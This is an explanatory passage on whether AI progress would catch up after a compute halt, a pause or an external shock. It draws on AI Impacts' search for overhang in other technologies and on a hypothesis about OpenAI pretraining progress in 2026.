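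By the end of a one-year halt in compute growth, the time horizon would be about eight months behind its old path. If compute then resumed its normal growth, the gap would widen towards twelve months, because researchers would already have found the easier ideas during the halt and the larger experiments needed for harder ones would all come a year late. Closing the gap would require compute or research labour to grow faster than before.

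The argument that progress would catch up is usually called hardware overhang, and people mostly make it about a deliberate pause. If governments banned more capable AI for five years, chips would keep improving. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and capabilities might jump back to their old trend.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs, drawn from a database with 135 entries and from 21 of the group's own case studies. To qualify, a graph had to show a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend as better inputs became available. None of the graphs showed all three.

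The land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend after an outside shock interrupted progress. It stopped rising in 1939, and the war diverted industry to other work while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get those engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose very quickly for two years but stalled again just short of its pre-war trend. Optical cables did return to their trend after a pause, but a technical problem caused that pause, since the next generation needed three design changes at once.

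AI Impacts suggests several reasons why halted technologies rarely catch up. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. Investors lose interest in a technology that has stopped advancing, and skilled people leave for other fields and return slowly. The inputs may also stop improving if the halted technology was their main use. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump ahead.

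The search is useful but doesn't settle the question for AI. Many of the graphs had no clear trend to return to, and a pause of a year or two could be hard to see in most of them. Few people had much to gain from a faster car, whereas AI companies have a strong incentive to make up lost time. But AI companies also buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, so if their orders fell for a long time, their own hardware would improve more slowly.

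An external shock also differs from a ban because it may prevent hardware from being made or installed. If only data centre construction stopped, as it might in a severe pandemic, developers would have a stock of chips to install afterwards. If chip factories closed, developers would have no such stock, but they would have ideas that researchers had developed in small experiments and couldn't yet try at full scale. A financial crash could leave few stockpiled chips or new ideas if companies cancelled orders and dismissed researchers, though chips would probably be cheaper when funding returned.

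OpenAI's loss data may contain a recent example of stored ideas and unused compute producing rapid progress. Commenting on METR's analysis, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, on much more compute than its earlier runs had used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around then as two years of research coming to fruition. gw presents this account as the leading hypothesis, not as an established fact.

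If gw is right, developers can use a backlog within months once an obstacle disappears. But the obstacle was inside one company, which kept its researchers, its funding and its growing supply of chips. A developer coming out of a war or a financial crisis might have lost some of each.
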